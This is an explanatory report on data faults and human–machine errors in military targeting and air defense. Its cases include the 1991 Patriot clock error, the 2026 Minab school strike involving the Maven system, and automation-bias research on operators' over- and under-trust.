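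## Faults in the data a system uses during a mission

Even a well-trained model depends on the data it receives from sensors, clocks, maps, databases and radio messages during a mission. Each stage of a system usually checks only that its input has the right format and a plausible value, then treats it as true. A coordinate 300 meters from the real target passes both checks.

### Sensor readings and time stamps

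A faulty sensor that keeps producing believable numbers is harder to notice than a dead one. Suppose a hard landing knocks a drone's camera 1 degree out of line. The video looks normal, but the software that turns a spot in the picture into a position on the map will place an object 5 kilometers away about 87 meters to one side. Averaging 100 readings with independent random errors of 10 meters reduces the error to about 1 meter, but it doesn't reduce the 87-meter offset, which is the same in every reading.

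A sensor can also freeze and repeat its last value. A check for impossible values would miss an altimeter frozen at 400 meters, because that is a possible altitude. Checking whether the reading changes while the aircraft climbs would catch the fault.

Each reading also needs a time stamp, because targets move. A truck traveling at 15 meters per second covers 900 meters in a minute. If a report on the truck arrives a minute late with the correct stamp, software can estimate how far the truck has moved along its course. If the receiving computer instead stamps the report with the time of arrival, the map shows the truck 900 meters behind its true position, and the report appears current.

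### The Patriot clock error at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* puts the number of wounded at 97. A Patriot air-defense battery was protecting the nearby air base but never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to an error in how the battery's computer converted time. The computer's software used no machine learning, but any system that tracks moving targets has to make similar calculations.

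When the radar detected an object that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. It then processed only the signals from the range gate, a limited area around the predicted position. If the computer found an object inside the gate, it confirmed that the target was a Scud.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, so after 100 hours it stood at 3,600,000. To get seconds, the computer had to multiply the count by one tenth. Computers store numbers in binary, and one tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form:

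0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011… (binary)

The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it had to cut the digits off. GAO gives the size of the registers but not the stored number. Keeping 23 binary places, with the remaining bit for the sign, reproduces GAO's figures:

stored value = 838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0999999046

error per tick = 0.1 − 0.0999999046 ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds

error after 100 hours = 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

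An error of a third of a second matters when the target is a ballistic missile. GAO calculated how far the range gate moved away from the target as the system kept running:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

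The shift is the clock error multiplied by the missile's speed, and the table implies a speed of about 2,000 meters per second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 meters per second, which would make the last shift about 575 meters. The battery at Dhahran would have missed the Scud at either speed. Army officials told GAO that the Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which took about 20 hours, and the battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

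GAO does not explain why the clock error did not cancel out. The prediction depends on the time between two detections, and if both times contained nearly the same error, subtracting one from the other would remove almost all of it. A shift of 687 meters requires one time with the error and another without it, which could happen if two parts of the program converted the clock differently. Like GAO, Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* describes a clock value that the computer cut short during conversion, with an error proportional to the running time.

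The fault produced no error message because the computer used the gate as a filter and discarded signals from outside it, including those from the real missile. The computer would also find the gate empty after a false detection, so the crew had no sign that the calculation had gone wrong.

The same fault would have been almost harmless in the conditions engineers designed the Patriot for. They expected it to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to 1,500 miles per hour, and to move after a few hours in one place. After 4 hours, the clock error would shift the gate by about 9 meters for an aircraft at that speed. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in place for long periods and faced targets more than twice as fast.

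On February 11, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after 8 hours. Officials assumed that other users didn't run the system for that long, and they never calculated when the shift would become disabling. They released corrected software on February 16, and on February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. Until then, restarting the system every few hours would have reset the clock, and each restart would have taken 60 to 90 seconds.

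The Israelis had found the problem because they attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had portable recorders too, but didn't use them because they feared the recorders would shut the system down.

### Matching tracks from several sensors

Armed forces combine reports from many sensors in one picture, so software has to decide whether two reports describe the same object. A common test compares the distance between the reported positions with the error to expect in that distance:

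d = |x₁ − x₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two positions, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical errors of the two sensors. If d is below a chosen threshold, such as 3, the software merges the reports into one track. Suppose a radar has a typical error of 30 meters and a drone's camera has a typical error of 40 meters. The expected error in the distance is √(900 + 1,600) = 50 meters. With a threshold of 3, the software merges reports less than 150 meters apart.

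Suppose both sensors detect the same aircraft, which flies at 250 meters per second, but one sensor's clock is one second behind. The reports are then about 250 meters apart, so d is 5. The map shows two aircraft, and an air-defense crew might fire at both.

The opposite mistake is to merge two objects. If a missile launcher and a milk truck drive 100 meters apart on the same road, d is 2, and the software may treat them as one vehicle or swap their labels when one overtakes the other. After a swap, the milk truck has the label "launcher" and a smooth, unbroken track, so the identification looks more reliable than a fresh detection would. Only another close look at the vehicle would reveal the error. Raising the threshold to 6 would fix the slow-clock case, but the software would then merge separate vehicles up to 300 meters apart.

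Combining reports can also create false confidence. If two independent sensors each locate a vehicle with a typical error of 40 meters, the average of their positions has a typical error of about 28 meters. But if the second report is a copy of the first, relayed through another headquarters, the typical error is still 40 meters while the display shows 28. Software can avoid this only if every report includes a record of where it came from.

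### Messages between systems

Radio links lose, delay and reorder messages. Engineers protect each message with a checksum, a number calculated from its contents, which the receiver recalculates to see whether anything changed on the way. A checksum doesn't reveal whether the message was already wrong when it was sent, or whether the receiver interprets it differently from the sender.

Suppose one program writes a latitude of 30 degrees 30 minutes as "30.30" and another reads that as decimal degrees. The correct decimal value is 30.50, so the second program places the target 0.2 degrees, or about 22 kilometers, too far south. Someone would probably notice an error that large, but could much more easily miss one of 100 meters, which can arise when two maps use different reference systems.

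Converting data from one format to another can also lose information. A recognition model may label a vehicle "launcher, 55 percent," but if the message format has no field for confidence, the commander's map will show the same launcher symbol as it would for 99 percent, and anyone relying on the map won't see that the label was doubtful. An enemy can exploit all these links by sending false signals, but they also fail without enemy action.

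### Records of places that have changed

Information about buildings goes out of date over years, and nothing alerts users when a building no longer matches its record. The recorded coordinates remain exact, so a precise weapon will hit the building at that location even if it is now the wrong target.

The central US database of such records, the MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of reporting on the subject. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data were sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

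### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 100 children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the time of the strike at about 10:45 a.m.

Most of the details come from anonymous people who described the Pentagon's internal investigation to Bloomberg. Bloomberg's two main reports appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (June 2026) and *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (September 2026). In the September report, officials directly involved in the investigation said the strike resulted from an accumulation of small decisions and missed chances.

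The first fault was an outdated classification. The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the naval branch of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and the US database still listed it as a military site. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. Anyone could also have found the school on the internet, as the Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes.

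At least one American intelligence analyst remarked on the changes in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times in June, but did so in a digital tool with no link to the official database that the military uses to develop targets, and the remark never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the same building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) to create the coordinates for the strike, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relays The New York Times.

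The second fault was haste. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express reports that staff had only days to assess and approve those targets because diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before. The number of staff isn't public, but if ten teams had worked around the clock for three days, each would have had 43 minutes per target for all the checks. The Decoder reports that the number of targets passed 3,000 within days.

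By then Maven, the Pentagon program whose recognition models the previous section described, had grown into the Maven Smart System. This Palantir software combines more than 150 data sources and helps staff choose, rank and assign targets. The Minab site was entered into Maven under its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take staff hours, but people involved in the Pentagon's review said Maven had cut much of that work to minutes.

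The site then went through the usual reviews by analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. According to The New Indian Express, confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout. If five reviewers each had an independent 50 percent chance of noticing an error, all five would miss it only about 3 percent of the time. But when all five start from the same database entry, their agreement, like the copied sensor report, adds confidence without adding evidence.

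Officials told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it's unclear why. An analyst who believes the software checks the age of records has less reason to check it personally, so if the software has no such function, the age may go unchecked.

Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm also did not review the Minab site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for this work by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had gone from 10 people to 1. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

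### Disputes over AI, responsibility and the death toll

Whether AI contributed depends partly on what counts as a contribution. Semafor's sources, mostly former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blamed human analysts. From their accounts, Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since comparing images or doing a simple internet search could have revealed the school. In this account, the site came from a target list the military had compiled over decades.

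The officials who spoke to Bloomberg six months later faulted "an overreliance" on AI. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that no evidence pointed to its software as the cause. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They added that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract.

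These accounts are largely compatible. The wrong classification was years older than the Maven Smart System's role in the war, so AI did not create it. Maven helped staff process the wrong record faster, and some of them apparently relied on it for a check that Palantir says it was not meant to do. Bloomberg's sources are better placed than Semafor's to know what the investigators found, but they are anonymous, and Palantir has an interest in keeping its contract. The system's logs could show whether Maven displayed the record's date and whether anyone opened the record. Nothing in the reporting indicates that the attack on the school went ahead without a human decision.

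President Trump has denied American responsibility, first suggesting that Iran had fired the missile and then saying in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. But weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The US military's first assessments also pointed to the United States within a week.

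According to Hindustan Times, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds in September to believe that the strike was a war crime. The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

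Death tolls also differ. Bloomberg reported nearly 200 dead in June, including an estimated 120 children, and more than 150 dead in September, including at least 123 children. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported at least 175 dead in March, and Livingstone at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults. Some of the confusion may arise because 168 is the total in one account and the number of children in another.

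### What the Pentagon has not published

The Pentagon has not released its investigation of the Iran school strike. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it, and the general's team submitted its findings in April. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were pressing for the findings. Officials said in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In November, CBS News' *Why is Hegseth facing impeachment?* reported that the United States had still not directly accepted responsibility.

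The military also skipped a standard review. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) reports that DIA analysts almost always examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence after a notable strike, but that nobody had asked them to do so by early July. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had allowed only a handful of officers access to the investigation's interviews, although the lessons could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. A US official, however, said that the independent investigation was meant to replace the DIA's review and took longer because the failures went back years.

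It is also unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

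The most important missing number for estimating reliability is how many of the other targets had wrong or outdated records. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether Minab was the only such error among more than 1,000 targets or one of many.

### What each remedy would have caught

An age limit on records would require someone to recheck any target whose information is older than, say, two years. Its effect would depend heavily on which date it uses. Analysts reviewed the Minab building several times after 2019, so a limit counted from the last review might not have flagged the record, but one counted from the date of the evidence for the building's classification would have.

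Age limits also add work. If 600 of 1,000 records were too old and each new look took 30 minutes, the extra work would be 300 hours, or 30 hours each for ten analysts. A commander in a hurry might waive the rule. The Patriot needed a similar limit on how long it ran between restarts, which would have taken little time to follow. An instruction to restart the system every 8 hours would have kept the Scud inside the range gate.

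Provenance is a record of where each piece of information came from, who entered it and when. It would expose copied sensor reports. In the Minab case, it could also have shown reviewers that their shared confidence was based on a single old classification. It would not have shown that the building was now a school, and a reviewer with a few minutes per target might not have read it.

Cross-checks compare a record with an independent source. A search of online maps would probably have found the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti. But many places do not appear online, and an enemy could create fake listings to protect real military sites. The school also stood less than 100 yards from an active base, so a slightly misplaced marker could have left the reviewer unsure which building it marked.

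Comparing satellite images is a stronger check if analysts choose the right older image. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019 and already showed the wall. Software that compared them with images from 2026 would have found the same wall in both and might have reported no important change. To reveal the change, the older image had to date from when the site was still part of the base.

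For the Patriot, a useful cross-check would have compared the range gate with the radar's wider search. If the search kept detecting fast objects that never appeared in their gates, the software could have warned the crew.

Linking the databases would have addressed the most specific failure at Minab, that the analyst's remark stayed in one database. But a comment attached to one record among thousands can still go unread. The link would have worked reliably only if the remark had changed the classification or blocked approval until someone resolved it. Links can also spread a wrong entry from one database to all the others, and they don't help when nobody has noticed that a site has changed.

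After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. It is hard to judge how well they work without the number of records checked, errors missed and false alarms raised. If they search only the data already in Maven, they would miss a remark like the one from 2019, which was in a separate tool.

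## Faults between operators and machines

Armed forces usually rely on an operator to catch the errors their software misses. The value of that check depends on how many of the machine's errors the operator catches and how often the operator overrules the machine when it is right.

### What a human check is worth

Suppose a model errs in 5 percent of cases. If the operator catches 80 percent of the errors, 1 percent of all cases still end wrongly. If the operator catches only 30 percent, 3.5 percent do. The full formula also counts the correct answers that the operator rejects:

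final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Here e is the model's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the operator catches, and w is the share of its correct answers that the operator wrongly rejects. If e is 5 percent and c is 80 percent, an operator who also rejects 5 percent of the correct answers brings the final error rate to 1 + 4.75 = 5.75 percent, which is higher than the model's own 5 percent. When the model is more accurate, a lower rate of wrong rejections is enough to cancel the operator's benefit. If e is 1 percent, an operator who still catches 80 percent of the errors does more harm than good by rejecting more than about 0.8 percent of the correct answers.

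The formula gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, but a commander may consider one worse than the other. Rejecting a real target may only mean that someone has to look again, but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building. An operator who raises the overall error rate can still be worth having if most of the remaining errors are missed targets.

Checking also takes labor. At an assumed 30 minutes each, 1,000 targets require 500 staff-hours. Finishing within a day would require about 21 people working at all times, or 63 people in eight-hour shifts. If 5 percent of the targets are wrong, reviewers who catch 80 percent of the 50 errors find 40, or one per 12.5 staff-hours. Cutting the review to 15 minutes per target would save 250 staff-hours, but if the catch rate then fell to 50 percent, 15 more wrong targets would get through.

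### How the check fails

Over-trust lowers c. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. An officer who approves a strike on a farm truck because the system labeled it "launcher" makes an error of commission, while a sailor who overlooks an approaching boat because no alarm sounded makes an error of omission.

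Better software can make over-trust worse. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more over-trust errors with a consistently highly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If an upgrade halves a model's error rate from 5 to 2.5 percent, but the operator relaxes and catches 30 percent of errors instead of 80, uncaught errors rise from 1 to 1.75 percent of cases.

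Under-trust raises w or leads a unit to stop using the tool altogether. Special operators in Somalia had good reason to stop using Maven's first algorithms. The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes had less reason to distrust the ship's Aegis combat system in 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

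An operator can also be wrong about which mode the machine is in. The same command may prepare a weapon in one mode and fire it in another. The mission can then fail even if the operator judged the target correctly, because the command has an effect that nobody intended.

Long, uneventful monitoring wears down attention. Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who was in charge of the Army's air-defense center, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The remark appears in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot missile system for decades. An operator whose attention has drifted has to work out what is happening before deciding what to do, and may have only a minute for both.

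Displays can hide uncertainty, leaving even an alert operator with no reason to check further. A map symbol may not show how confident the software is, and a missing radio reply looks the same whether an aircraft stayed silent or the receiver is broken.

Finally, a member of the team may notice the error but not stop it. In a crowded control room, a junior sailor may assume that the captain has better information, or may call out a warning that nobody has a duty to answer.

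### Experiments on trust in AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds, and some of the aircraft's features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, a "team member" then suggested an answer, and the participant could switch to it. The instructions described this team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. Whether the suggestion was right was random.

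Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds in which they could. Their response to AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20 percent of the time, those in the middle 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. For familiarity alone (how much people had heard or read about AI), the figures were 19, 29 and 22 percent. People who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every one right.

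The researchers conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it too much. The switching rates alone can't establish this, because switching to a correct suggestion is good judgment. The share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one is more informative. Among people who had done poorly in practice, that share rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

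In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful person could see the right answer:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
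| Followed wrong advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, estimated share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct advice, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. They were also much better at the task, while the public scored little better than chance during practice. But the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Testing also mattered to the cadets, who switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the aid was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The public's rates barely differed between the two. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no significant difference to the cadets.

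West Point's teaching about AI may explain the cadets' caution, but the experiment can't show this. The cadets were volunteers, 45 percent of those invited, and the public had taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets' low rate is also based on only 20 cases in which they followed wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as evidence of under-trust, since both groups passed up correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, but the counts give some reason to doubt this. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44 percent of all rounds came with AI advice, so roughly 520 of the easier rounds should have included it. The analysis covers 516. It therefore seems to include nearly every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, although the researchers say they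 selected advice that contradicted it. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

The experiment also made checking easier than it often is in service. Participants had to give their own answer before they saw the machine's, while users of a system such as Maven may see the machine's recommendation first. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, and its cadets were not yet officers. Earlier surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that some military respondents trusted AI in principle but held conservative views on its proper use. Those surveys measured attitudes, and people with cautious attitudes may act less cautiously on a night shift with hundreds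 of targets to approve.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Twelve years after the clock error at Dhahran, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. In the early hours of March 23, 2003, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and the battery's operators saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft through the Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired in self-defense.

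*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary, lists eight contributory factors. The Patriot battery's computer used criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and these were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the cockpit may not have displayed a warning of the fault. The battery could send encrypted queries but did not have the codes loaded for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighboring battery and knew little about other air traffic.

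Training also contributed. The Ministry of Defence found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their exercises had not focused on identifying false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The two findings are compatible, but the American one gives an air force little reason to change the Patriot.

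Commanders responded to the first shooting by asking batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before a missile was fired. But the software stayed in automatic mode, so bringing a launcher to ready could now fire a missile by mistake. On April 2, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and the missile killed Lt. Nathan White, the pilot of a Navy F/A-18C.

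Accounts of the crews' conduct differ. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command concluded that two batteries had misidentified the jet as a missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but its summary gave no details. Hawley, who assessed both shootings for the Army, wrote that the crews did what they had been trained to do. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he did not abort the missile in flight, which Hawley considered a judgment made in hindsight. Giving an ambiguous order could breach a written procedure and still be normal practice in the unit, so both accounts may be partly right.

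The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance over the whole 30-day campaign. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and eight of those engagements were confirmed successes and one a probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. The panel concluded that a largely automatic protocol, run by operators trained to trust the software, would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

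If the Patriot's software mistook only 1 friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about 4 false missile tracks alongside the 9 real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be triggered by friendly aircraft. By Hawley's count, 2 of the Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were not a concern. The Army at first told Patriot units not to use the mode, but trust in it grew after crews used it against Scuds in 1991. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that some of the officers' skills for following other air traffic had weakened because 12 years of training had focused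 on ballistic missiles. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that Vane worried about an "unwarranted trust in automation."

### The USS Gettysburg shooting

Shortly before 2 a.m. on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F that was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. About a minute later, the cruiser fired a second missile, which passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18. The Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, had been firing drones and anti-ship missiles at the carrier and its escorts, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles.

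The Navy published its 152-page investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of the equipment. The cruiser's IFF had failed intermittently in several ways during the deployment, and the sailors on watch did not know that it was not working that night. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage for a helicopter landing and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar plane overhead had problems too.

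The hidden IFF failure changed what a missing reply meant. Suppose 2 percent of friendly aircraft normally fail to reply, and missiles never reply. A missing reply is then strong evidence of a missile, because it is 50 times more likely from a missile than from a friendly aircraft. When the ship's own IFF is down, the ship gets no reply from either, so a missing reply does not help distinguish them. A sailor who doesn't know about the failure will still treat it as strong evidence.

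Some of the failures were in teamwork. The cruiser coordinated air defense for the whole group, but it had operated with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning that day's air strikes. Crew members ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The Navy, in a statement quoted by Janes, also blamed a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser," meaning nobody spoke up firmly enough to stop the mistake. Investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent," but added that action at several levels could have prevented it.

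The human part differed in the three cases:

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18C, 2003 | F/A-18F, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken for | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile | Anti-ship missile |
| What misled the crew | Missile symbol, no IFF reply | False track from radar interference | Silence from an IFF that had failed unnoticed |
| Act that led to the launch | Crew chose to fire | Order to ready launchers, in automatic mode | Captain chose to fire |
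| Main fault between people and machine | Over-trust | Confusion about the mode | Hidden faults, and warnings that did not stop the shot |

None of these accounts describes a learned model. The Patriot's maker describes it as automated with a human override, and its computer compared tracks with criteria that people had programmed. The War Zone describes Aegis as a centralized, automated system for command and weapons control, and the faults it reports were in software code and the links between systems. Even so, Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* discusses the Patriot, and Horowitz and Kahn cite the 2003 shootings as a warning for AI.

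The shootings are good evidence of how people supervise fast automation, and this evidence should carry over to AI. They are less useful for deciding how to repair an AI system, because a learned model has no written criteria that an engineer could narrow. A 2026 friendly-fire case in Kuwait can't yet be added to the comparison because its cause is unsettled. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* reported that the investigation was still under way, and that most observers suspected a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot while anonymous sources in The Wall Street Journal blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18.

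### Drawing both decision loops

Engineers can look for such faults before they build a system. A common military model divides a decision into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Earlier researchers had drawn one such loop for the operator and one for the machine, with arrows where information passes between them. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, turned these diagrams into a procedure with five steps:

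1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine in separate lanes.
2. Mark every point where one passes something to the other.
3. Go through a general list of failure modes at each of these points.
4. Rewrite each one that applies in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace it back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Some of these faults concern the operator's intent, such as using an output for a purpose the system's designers did not plan (misuse) or ignoring it (disuse). The others concern the output itself. Analysts ask how often it is acceptable, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether the same input always gives the same answer, and whether a small change in the input can cause a large change in the answer. They also ask how the system reports its confidence and how it behaves at the limits of its intended operating conditions.

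Larwood and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on an invented air-traffic system that recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the schedule. One failure mode is that the controller can't understand a recommendation in time. Traced forward, this failure wastes the time the system was supposed to save. After several such episodes, the controller may stop reading the recommendations or start accepting them without understanding them. Traced back, it may come from unusual data or from a recommended sequence that keeps changing with small changes in the input. Designers could steady the sequence by having the software revise it only when the new one is clearly better.

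The Tornado shooting fits the same scheme:

| Point of contact | Fault | Traced back | Traced forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer shows the track to the crew | Missile symbol for an aircraft | Very broad criteria | Crew believes it is under attack |
| Crew checks the track by IFF | No reply from a friendly aircraft | Aircraft's IFF fault, codes not loaded | Crew takes the silence as confirmation |
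| Crew orders the launch | Order comes before the flight path changes | Training to engage early | Computer has no time to reclassify |

The diagram also shows a weakness in the crew's check. The Ministry of Defence notes that the Patriot's computer already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its signs of a hostile missile. When the crew saw the missile symbol and then noted that there was no IFF reply, they were partly counting the same evidence twice. An analyst who traced both arrows back to the IFF could have found this double counting before the war.

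That example relies on hindsight, whereas a design team would have to anticipate the faults. Larwood and colleagues did not test whether the procedure helps teams find more faults. They present it as a supplement to established work on human factors and system safety. The procedure is attractive mainly because changing a diagram costs much less than changing a finished weapon.

### Training, displays and time

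Training can make operators more or less careful. The Tornado inquiry described the Patriot crew as fully trained, but their training had taught them to trust the system. A better program would include false tracks, silent friendly aircraft and broken sensors in the drills. Instructors could then measure how many errors each crew catches and how many correct warnings it rejects, which are c and w in the formula. The West Point results suggest that people can learn to weigh a machine's advice, though they don't show how much of the cadets' performance came from training. After the Gettysburg shooting, the Navy started 15 initiatives in its combat training, but none of the published accounts reports their effect on error rates.

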